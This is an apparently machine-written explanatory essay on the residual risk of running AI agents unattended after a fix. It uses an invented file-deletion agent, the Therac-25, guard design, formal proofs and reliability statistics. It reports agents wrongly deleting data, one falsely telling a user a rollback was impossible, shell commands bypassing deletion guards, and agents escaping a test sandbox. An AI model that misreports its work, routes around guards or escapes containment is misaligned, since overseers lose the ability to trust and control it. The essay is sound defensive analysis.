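# Residual risk in unattended autonomous systems after a failure has been fixed

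## What remains after a fix, and why the absence of a supervisor matters

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken measures to reduce it. An unattended system acts for long periods with no person positioned to notice and stop a harmful action before it takes effect. When such a system has failed and its operators have repaired it, residual risk becomes a practical concern, because somebody has to decide whether to leave the system alone again. Operators of spacecraft, medical devices and automated trading systems have faced that decision for decades, and people who use AI agents in ordinary offices now face it too. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a database, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly by human oversight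 that occurs far less often than the system acts. An agent left to work overnight is an extreme case.

### Failures, faults and residual risk

Computer engineers settled most of the vocabulary before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. Correct service means doing the job the system is there to do, so a system can meet every line of its written specification and still fail because the specification described the job badly. This happens easily with agents, whose specification may be two sentences of ordinary English.

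A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of a failure. After an incident, operators repair the cause they believe in, which may not be the actual one. A fault can also lie dormant in a system for years until some input or condition activates it.

A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause and that the same change would prevent. A guardrail is any rule, filter, instruction or technical barrier meant to prevent a harmful action. A novel failure belongs to a class that has not yet been seen in a given system and for which nobody wrote a guardrail. A kind of deletion that other companies know well is therefore still novel to a company that has never experienced it.

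ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". In the guide, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people or property are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm if it does. The guide lists supervision among its examples of risk reduction measures, alongside protective devices and training.

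Under these definitions, removing the supervisor raises a system's residual risk even if its software hasn't changed. An agent's good behaviour while an engineer supervises it is evidence about the agent and the engineer together.

The ISO/IEC guide cautions that "safe" means protected only from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, although the public tends to take it to mean protected from all hazards. A fix deals with a newly recognized hazard but does nothing about hazards nobody has recognized yet.

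### An invented example: the storage agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A company's agent runs 500 times a night to delete unneeded files from its cloud storage. In its first twenty nights, or 10,000 runs, it wrongly deletes files four times. Three of those failures have one cause and the fourth has another, so there are two failure classes. The company's engineers fix both causes.

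A faulty run deletes 50 files a minute for as long as it continues. Staff look at the results eight hours later, so one undetected fault can delete 24,000 files.

For three reasons, the agent could still fail if it is allowed to run alone tonight, even though no known causes of failure remain.

### What can remain after a fix

The same cause can return in another form. Suppose the three related deletions happened because the agent assumed that nobody used a folder with "old" in its name. (Syed and colleagues give a nearly identical example of a misinterpreted instruction, in which an agent deletes active files that match "old".) If the engineers add a rule that protects any folder with "old" in its name, the agent will still infer disuse from names and could delete an active folder called "archive".

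Documented cases follow the same pattern. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter had checked the text of a command but missed its effect. A filter that blocks only `rm`, the usual delete command, still allows other ways to delete files, such as `unlink`, `find -delete` and a one-line Python program.

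Other faults may already be present but dormant, as one was before Google's worldwide cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Google had added code to Service Control, the system that checks incoming requests against usage quotas, and released it region by region without trouble. According to the incident report that Willison (2025) quoted, the faulty path could run only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control went into a crash loop around the world. Twenty nights of tidying can likewise fail to test what the agent would do on the last day of a financial year, or with a folder that two departments share.

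Later changes can also create faults that did not exist when the engineers closed the ticket. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during a system's working life as maintenance, and they treat maintenance as a form of development, with the same opportunities for mistakes. Taylor (2019) says in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles* that making any change to a service increases the risk of an incident. Some changes affect the agent without anyone at the company modifying it, such as when the storage provider alters its interface or a colleague widens a permission for an unrelated purpose.

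A fix changes the system, so it can introduce new risks. ISO/IEC asks standards writers to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one. Protective work on agents has gone wrong in roughly this way. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's model Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards (*Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*).

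These possibilities are worth keeping apart because a quiet period means something different for each. A month without incident is some evidence against dormant faults, at least under the conditions that occurred that month. It provides very little evidence about a change somebody made yesterday. If the fix blocked only one form of the original cause, the month is reassuring only to the extent that the other forms had a chance to appear.

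### What a supervisor does

A person watching a system notices that something is wrong, interprets it, interrupts the system and repairs the damage. No guardrail prevented the June 2025 outage, but people were able to deal with it. According to Google's report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata, engineers were assessing the incident within 2 minutes. Within 10, they had found the root cause and were putting in place a switch to disable the failing path. Bypassing the faulty check let most regions recover within two hours, and the whole outage lasted three (Google, 2025). If nobody had looked until the next morning, it would have lasted until then.

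*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented incidents for what people could know, see, stop and undo. The breakdowns match a supervisor's tasks fairly closely. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it, and the agent was leading the work in 54 of those. Attempts to stop the system or hand control back to a person failed in 42 incidents, and 42 incidents had no effective repair. The categories overlap, and the counts describe what people reported, so they don't show how often agents fail in general.

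Interpretation is probably the hardest of these tasks to replace. A program can count deletions, but whether a thousand deletions are useful cleanup or a disaster depends on what the company wanted. Agents have a poor record of judging this for themselves. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could establish the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account of events in 11%. Where users' awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately. That figure is somewhat too high, since harm that nobody notices rarely becomes a public report. Even so, most of this immediate detection is lost when an agent runs overnight with nobody watching.

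Repair also suffers without a supervisor. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live one that customers depend on, and told the founder that a rollback was impossible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts that the platform's rollback restored the data. An operation that relied on the agent's report would have treated the data as lost.

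Even so, a supervisor is not a complete defence. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and the agent that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS needed about nine seconds. Both acted faster than anyone could read a log. Supervisors also pay less attention when a system behaves well, and a system whose supervisor isn't paying attention is unattended in practice. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver whose hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot steered on his final trip.

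Incident statistics do not establish how much supervision reduces harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 disclosed events. Among the records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 8% of those involving approval-gated copilots ended in real harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues do not interpret this difference as a measured effect of supervision. The registry does not record how many agents ran without trouble, and the approval-gated group consists almost entirely of researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which seldom involve real victims whatever the level of autonomy. The registry does show that agents can cause harm without an attacker. It contains 92 safety failures with no adversary, 87 of which had real consequences.

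Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when no person is supervising an agent, the work of checking moves into the software around it: its permissions, logs, required pauses, independent checks on results and means of recovery. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agent systems for descriptions of these controls. Logs and other monitoring were clearly described in 37, pauses before a consequential action in 6, and recovery in 2. One person did most of the classification, and real systems may have protections that their documents omit. Still, the imbalance is large, and it is a problem for unattended use because a log mostly helps someone who reads it afterward.

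### Expected loss in one night

A simple formula shows where the supervisor enters the calculation. Its ingredients are familiar from the running of internet services, where Taylor describes the harm from incidents in terms of how often they happen, how steeply things get worse, and how long people take to detect and mitigate them. For one night of unattended running:

E = n × p × d × t + U

Here E is the expected loss, n the number of runs, p the chance that a run fails, d the damage a failing run does per minute, and t the number of minutes until something stops it. U is the expected cost of losses that cannot be undone. To add the two parts, an operator has to express both in the same unit, normally money, in which case d is the cost of repairing the damage done per minute.

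Before the repairs, the storage agent failed in 4 of 10,000 runs, so the probability that a run would fail, p, was 0.0004. At 500 runs a night, that gave an average of 0.2 faulty runs a night, or one every five nights. A faulty run lost 50 files a minute, so if nobody checked for eight hours, the expected loss was 0.2 × 50 × 480 = 4,800 files a night. A supervisor who stopped each faulty run after ten minutes would have reduced that to 0.2 × 50 × 10 = 100 files, a factor of 48, with no change to the agent or its faults.

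To lose no more files alone than the unrepaired agent would have lost under that supervisor, the repaired agent must have a failure chance lower by the same factor of 48. That is one failure in 120,000 runs, or one in 240 nights. The company has twenty nights of records, all from before the repairs.

An average loss of 4,800 files a night doesn't show how the losses are distributed. On most nights the company loses nothing, and on roughly one night in five it loses 24,000 files. It can lose far more in one night if faulty runs cluster, as they will when a bad change reaches every run at once. The formula still gives the right average if p is right, but a company that could absorb the loss of 24,000 files might not survive fifty runs failing on the same night.

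The invented deletion rate is also slow. The agent in Fadilpašić's report deleted files more than five hundred times faster. At that speed it would have removed 24,000 files in under a minute, so a supervisor who took ten minutes to react would not have saved any of them.

U is separate because some losses do not grow with time. If a password leaks in the first second, stopping the run quickly does not undo the leak. Of the public reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% described harm that was at least partly permanent. For the storage agent, U depends mainly on whether copies of the files exist somewhere the agent cannot delete them. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* describes three production databases that agents deleted. In all three cases, the data was restored from a layer the agent could not reach.

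The operator can look up n, measure d, and shorten t by sending someone to check sooner, but p is harder to determine. The figure of four in 10,000 describes the agent before its repairs, and nothing that has happened since justifies setting p to zero.

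## Checking whether a fix removes the cause or only blocks the observed case

How much the two repairs lowered the storage agent's chance of failure depends on what they cover. A repair that removes a cause prevents every failure it would have produced, including ones nobody has seen, while a repair that only blocks the observed case prevents that case and perhaps some similar ones. Engineers can't tell which kind they have by replaying the original incident, because both kinds will pass that test.

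### How a rule ends up narrower than the incident

The agent made three of its deletions because it assumed that nobody used a folder with "old" in its name. Suppose the company has 40 active folders that look abandoned because their names contain words such as "old", "archive", "backup" or "2023" (these numbers are invented too). The agent could delete any of the 40 by making the same mistaken inference.

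The incident report is based on three complaints about missing files. If the agent also emptied a folder that the accountants open once a year, nobody has complained about it yet, so the engineers can't learn from that case.

An engineer then describes what happened, and at least three descriptions would be accurate: "the agent deleted folders called 'old'", "the agent judged from a folder's name that nobody used it", and "the agent can delete a file without checking when anyone last opened it". The choice of description probably matters more than the code that follows, because it limits which failures the code can cover. A fix based on the first description would cover only the 6 of the 40 folders that have "old" in their names. A fix based on the second would cover all 40. A fix based on the third would also protect folders with neutral names that the agent assumes are unused for some other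 reason, such as the owner having left the company.

If the engineers choose the narrow description and make the delete tool refuse any path that contains "old", the rule covers only that tool. The agent can still overwrite a file, move it into a folder that another job empties each night, or shorten the retention period so that the storage provider deletes it.

Finally, a program has to match the rule against real folder names. If the comparison is case-sensitive, "OLD_invoices" and "Old contracts" do not match, and the rule protects 4 of the 40 folders. The rule also stops the agent from cleaning up "threshold_tests", because "threshold" contains the letters o-l-d. Staff will eventually ask for exceptions, and someone could get any of them wrong.

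The fix therefore covers a tenth of the folders that the original mistake put at risk, but it would still pass a replay of all three incidents.

Real deletions have varied just as much, and a rule written after one incident could easily have missed the next. Coding agents have deleted home directories, which hold nearly all of a user's files, in several different ways. In a case that Willison (2025) quoted, a cleanup command listed three project folders and then, by accident, the home directory, usually abbreviated `~`. The software company Docker describes an agent that created a folder literally named `~` and later tried to remove it. The agent left out the quotation marks, so the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, read the name as the home directory. In August 2026 an agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error, according to Tom's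 Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted one while trying to redefine the variable that stores the directory's location, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026).

### Therac-25

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, corrected one fault after another while patients kept receiving overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could kill the patient.

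After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, engineers at the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the failure. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position and redesigned it. AECL then claimed to have reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000, although its engineers had only guessed at the cause. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a later account, traces the trouble to investigators assuming that hardware was responsible and therefore looking only at hardware.

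The next fault AECL corrected was in how the software handled an operator's edits. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen. By then the software had begun setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. During that time it checked for edits only on its first pass through the relevant code, because that code cleared the flag that triggered the check. If the operator finished the correction within those eight seconds, the screen showed electrons and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The same thing happened to another patient at the clinic in April, and both patients died.

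The clinic's physicist and the operator reproduced the failure by practising until they could type the correction fast enough. AECL's engineers reproduced it only after they learned that typing speed mattered.

AECL first told clinics to take the cap off the up-arrow key and disable its contacts with electrical tape, which only blocked the observed case. It then changed the software to clear the flag only after setting all the magnets. This still left a gap, because another variable recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen but not whether it was still there, so AECL added a variable for the cursor's current position. Together, the two software changes appear to remove the cause of the Tyler overdoses.

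None of them corrected the fault that caused the next overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the software checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. The software was meant to keep the variable above zero by adding one on every pass. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the machine delivered the full beam without the check. The patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the fault by assigning the variable a fixed value other than zero.

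The typing fault and the counter fault have little in common as code, but both let a strong beam come on with the turntable in the wrong position. A barrier against that result would probably have stopped both. The older Therac-20 had such a barrier in its independent hardware interlocks. Its software contained the same typing fault, but the interlocks kept the beam off, and users noticed only blown fuses. The designers of the Therac-25 left those interlocks out and relied on software. AECL's final correction plan added hardware protection.

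Leveson and Turner caution that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors. Most computer-related accidents involve errors in the requirements, such as an omitted condition or a wrong assumption about the environment. That description fits agents fairly well. An agent that empties an active folder may be running code that works exactly as its programmers intended.

### Four kinds of guard

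For an unattended system, the most revealing property of a guard is what it does with an action nobody thought of.

| Guard | What it checks | An action nobody thought of | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden actions | Whether a command matches a known bad one | Goes ahead | A different command has the same effect |
| List of permitted actions | Whether a command matches a known acceptable one | Stops | A permitted command is broad enough to do harm |
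| Written instruction | Nothing, since the model reads it and decides | Depends on the model's interpretation | The model misreads it, or wrongly believes it is complying |
| Barrier enforced outside the agent | Whether an attempted effect crosses a set limit | Stops if it crosses the limit | The limit is in the wrong place, or a route leads around it |

Lists of forbidden actions are popular because they take almost no effort to write. Each incident adds one entry, so they always cover only failures that have already happened. Even a well-made list may block only some of the ways to carry out an action. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, a reply explains that the editor's deletion protection covers its built-in tools but that shell commands bypass it. For shell commands, the reply recommends a list of permitted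 actions or asking the user every time. Nobody is there to ask during an overnight run, which leaves only the list of permitted actions.

A list of permitted actions restricts an agent only as much as its broadest entry does. If the storage agent may run Python, it can in effect do anything that Python can do with the agent's permissions. A useful entry would be narrower, such as "move one file that nobody has opened for two years into quarantine". Writing such entries takes work, and the agent will regularly need to do something that isn't on the list.

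Written instructions are useful because they can express intentions that no list captures, such as "leave anything that looks important", but they don't block any action. Docker recounts that an investor gave Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork permission to delete only temporary Office files, and that the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs.

A barrier outside the agent, such as a storage account that cannot delete certain files, works regardless of what the model understood. It is the best of the four for irreversible actions. It can still have holes, and fixing one is little evidence that no others remain. In July 2026 OpenAI repaired a test environment that its agents had escaped, and within days the agents escaped again by other means.

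### The deletion of 48,000 files

A boundary can also be somewhere other than where its name suggests, as in the September 2026 case Fadilpašić reported, in which a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy that the developer called the mirror.

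Antipov (2026) recounts in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. These led into the live project. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but left the junctions themselves in place. The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror and 48,218, or about 87%, were in the live project. The developer also lost the local version history and had no current copy of the project elsewhere.

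These figures come from the developer's own analysis, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes the deletion as alleged. The mechanism is plausible whatever the exact count, because deletion scripts have long been known to follow links by mistake.

The developer's instruction was sensible, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent meant to disregard it. A stricter instruction might not have helped. A rule that allowed deletions only inside the mirror would have permitted all 55,550 deletions if it compared only the text of each path, because a path that runs through a junction still begins with the mirror's name. The rule would have stopped the 48,218 harmful deletions if it had first used the operating system to resolve each path to its actual location.

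The obvious fix after the incident is to forbid deletion scripts from following junctions, which is worth doing and would stop an exact repeat. But if the agent had been unable to write to the live project, the files would have survived even though nobody had thought about junctions.

### Rice's theorem

Even a cleverer filter could not examine every script before it runs and correctly determine whether it will do harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a particular behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. A behavioral property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks.

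No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a protected file. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P with its file operations switched off and then deletes a protected file. The new program deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

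Strictly, this applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

The theorem rules out a checker that always reaches a correct answer, but it allows one that sometimes reaches no answer. A guard can therefore be safe for the property it checks if it lets through only programs it can show to be harmless. Many programs are easy to judge, but the guard will also refuse some harmless ones because it cannot prove that they are harmless.

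For the storage agent, this could mean a guard that accepts requests to quarantine one file by its fixed identifier and refuses all scripts. Many of the refused scripts would have tidied the storage correctly. If 30 of the 500 nightly runs need a script, those 30 wait until morning. Delaying file cleanup does little harm, so the company should probably accept the wait. If an agent had to respond to a power failure, refusing to act would be dangerous too.

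A guard can also avoid prediction by checking each action when the agent attempts it. For example, an operating system can refuse to delete a read-only file without analysing the program that requested the deletion. The guard's rule must be about something it can observe. It can observe which folder a file is in, but not whether the sales department will want the file on Thursday, because that information isn't in the computer.

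### Can a proof make a guard complete?

There is a serious case that guards no longer have to come after incidents. Formal verification means stating a property of a program mathematically and proving that the program has it. The formal-methods firm Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that if AI can automate such proofs, security may stop depending on a race to patch the next flaw. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a language model produces nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

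In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proofs, which concern the libraries' compiled code, and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each proof extends the check from some inputs to every input under 64 MB, showing that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

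The proof is complete in a way that an incident-based rule is not, because it covers bad inputs whether or not anyone foresaw them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of this guarantee. The guarantee applies to 239 particular entry points into the libraries. It treats each program as single-threaded, with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, a type of processor. It doesn't establish that the libraries have no other bugs.

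Some of these limits are shrinking quickly. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic published a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, which is far more common than RISC-V, so an objection based on RISC-V being rare will not last long. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that proving properties of the finished machine code also removes the need to trust the compiler that produced it.

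Choosing which property to prove is a more lasting difficulty. A program that deletes the wrong 48,000 files and then exits normally fully satisfies the no-crash property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the program's surroundings. Their example is a project in which the head of Claude Code had a model formalize one of Anthropic's software kits and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs are real and welcome the result, but they deny that a run like this settles whether the code is correct.

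Assumptions can fail as well. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that a bug in an internal layer beneath a formally verified cryptographic library caused the library to produce wrong outputs. The account comes from a hostile critic, but the dispute it describes is over whether to blame the library or the layer, not whether the bug existed. Gunton examined a verification of parts of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification established strong security properties for those parts and had known limits, but reviewers later found gaps that nobody had listed. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), who makes verified libraries, recommends stating exactly what the proof covers, against which specification and under which assumptions.

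For the storage agent, a proof would be most useful for a small component. The company could build a deletion service, make it the agent's only way to delete files, and prove that the service never removes a file outside quarantine, whatever requests it receives. That property would then hold even if the language model made mistakes. The proof would assume that the agent holds no other credentials and that the storage provider's interface behaves as modeled. An engineer can check the credentials quickly, but the provider could later change its interface, which might invalidate the proof.

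Even if both assumptions hold, the agent could quarantine the payroll file an hour before payday. The service would have deleted nothing, but the staff would still not get paid on time, so a guard that blocks every deletion is no evidence that payroll is safe. The advocates of proof are right about harms that somebody can name and define precisely, and an operator worried about a few irreversible actions should use proof for those.

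### How often fixes have been wrong

The fixes described so far at least worked as intended, but often a fix is itself faulty. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems (Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system developed over 12 years). At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Concurrency bugs, such as the typing fault in the Therac-25, depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. They were the hardest bugs in the sample to fix correctly, and 39% of their fixes were wrong.

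If each of the storage company's two fixes independently had the same 14.8% to 24.4% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be between 27% and 43%. This is not an estimate for a real agent, because the study covers operating systems from 2011 and earlier. A rule for an AI agent in 2026 is different, perhaps easier to write and perhaps harder to test. In both cases, though, calling a failure fixed is a prediction, and such predictions have an error rate.

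Incorrect fixes happened partly because people didn't know the code well enough. People who had never touched the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes, and Yin and colleagues found that reviewers often lacked the relevant knowledge too. An agent's operators may know even less about the model, since nobody at their company built it.

Fixing a fault in one place may also leave it in another. *A Characterization Study of Repeated Bug Fixes* (Yue, Meng and Wang, 2017) examines cases in which developers had to make the same or nearly the same change in several places. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues) examines repairs that restored one feature and accidentally broke another. Searching for bugs similar to a known one has become much easier. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*,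 Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in open-source software partly by reading past fixes and looking for similar bugs that the developers hadn't addressed. An operator can have a model do the same with the latest repair before the agent runs unattended again.

### Questions to ask of a fix

The reviewer should preferably know the system but not have written the fix. For the storage agent, the review might go like this.

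- **What shows that this was the cause?** The engineers should be able to produce the failure with the fix removed and fail to produce it with the fix in place. If they never reproduced it, they are where AECL was after Hamilton, and any figure for the improvement describes a guess.
- **How does the description read without the incident's particulars?** Strike out the folder name, the command and the date. If nothing is left of the rule, it covers one case.
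- **By what other route could the same loss happen?** Someone should spend an hour trying to lose a test file by overwriting it, moving it, following a link to it or changing its retention period. An agent can help with this, on files that nobody needs.
- **Where else does the same mistake exist?** Other agents at the company may have copied the same instructions or use the same script.
- **Does the guard check the name or the thing?** A path, a command and a folder label are all names. The reviewer should find out what the guard does when the name and the location disagree.
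- **What happens to an action the guard doesn't recognize?** If it goes ahead, the fix depends on somebody having imagined every bad action in advance. If it stops, somebody should work out what a night of refusals would cost.
- **If there is a proof, what exactly does it prove, and which of its assumptions could stop being true?** The answer should name a person who will notice when one does.
- **What did the fix make possible that was impossible before?** A new quarantine folder can fill up, and a new exception for "threshold_tests" might also match something else.

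## Estimating the remaining risk from the running record

Reviewing the two repairs does not give the storage company a figure for p, the chance that a run of the repaired agent fails. Suppose the repaired agent runs for six nights, staff check the results each morning, and nobody finds a wrongly deleted file. The company now has 3,000 clean runs. The observed failure rate is zero, but p could still be above zero, so it is more useful to ask how high p could be without making six clean nights surprising.

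### The rule of three

Assume that every run fails with the same probability p and that no run influences another. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they keep satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

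p ≈ 3 / n

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). Six clean nights of 500 runs each make 3,000 runs, so they can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. An agent that failed at that rate would have a 1 − 0.999^500 = 39% chance of at least one failure per night.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 runs without failing only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent with that failure rate is more likely to pass if the company keeps trying. If the company starts ten counts, each after another useless repair, the chance that at least one reaches 3,000 is 40%.

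Six clean nights are not enough to show that the repairs helped. At the old failure rate of 4 in 10,000, the agent would have had a 30% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The company needs 7,500 clean runs, or 15 nights, before the bound falls to the old rate. I expect most companies could manage that.

Lower failure rates take much longer to demonstrate. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, or 600 nights. Showing a rate of 1 in 120,000, which is low enough to make up for the missing supervisor, takes 360,000 clean runs, or almost two years.

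These figures also hold only if staff notice every failure. If they notice only half of the wrongful deletions, six clean nights give a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

### The chance of another clean stretch

A company deciding whether to run a system unattended tonight may want a single probability instead of an upper bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated one in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* for a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. Their Bayesian method starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence.

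Call the failure rate λ, in failures per hour. Before seeing any evidence, treat every value of λ as equally plausible. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ clean hours the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Multiplying by t₀ makes the total equal to 1. The chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt) for any given λ, and averaging that over the updated belief gives

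P(no failure for a further t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero to infinity. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. With no other evidence, t clean hours support only an even chance of another t. A company that wants an even chance of a clean year needs to have seen a clean year.

After six clean nights, the storage agent has a 6/7 chance of a clean next night and a 14% chance of a failure. The 14% is lower than the 39% from the rule of three because it averages over all possible failure rates, weighted by how well each fits the record, while the 39% assumes the highest rate the rule allows.

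| Clean nights | Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of failure next night at that bound | Chance of failure next night, averaged over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 14% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 14% | 5% |
| 60 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 600 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Littlewood and Strigini concede that treating all failure rates as equally plausible is unrealistic, and an engineer who knows the agent well could reasonably start with a more favourable belief. But they also calculated how favourable that belief would have to be. Suppose a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and its testers have seen it run for 1,000 hours without failure. In their examples, an observer could conclude that the system met the requirement only by believing before the test that it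 had almost an even chance of lasting that long, so the test contributed very little. Similarly, an operator who feels sure of an agent after one week without failures was probably nearly as sure before the week began.

### Testing faster than real time

The company might try to collect its runs in fewer than 600 nights. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, examines this approach for aircraft systems, which may be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and ten thousand copies running at once would still take 114 years to produce one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises how hard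 it is to demonstrate such reliability by statistical testing.

An office agent doesn't need reliability that high. One failure in 240 eight-hour nights is about 5 failures in 10,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also show that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives few inputs in real use, if testers can supply those inputs much faster. If the system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the billion-to-one requirement takes 1.3 years of testing.

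The storage company could similarly copy its folders into a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach, and run many copies of the agent there. It could probably finish 300,000 runs in weeks.

Checking the results would be harder. Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs one minute to judge whether the agent deleted the right files, checking 300,000 runs takes 5,000 hours. A program could do the checking if the company planted files already marked as wanted or unwanted, but the company would then learn only how the agent treats planted files, which may differ from how it treats real ones.

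### Failure classes that nobody has seen

A count of clean runs doesn't distinguish between types of failure. The company may also want to know the chance of a novel failure, one from a class that neither repair addresses. Its old record provides some information about this chance, even though by definition it contains no such failure.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of classes that have appeared exactly once:

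chance that the next run shows a new class ≈ (classes seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

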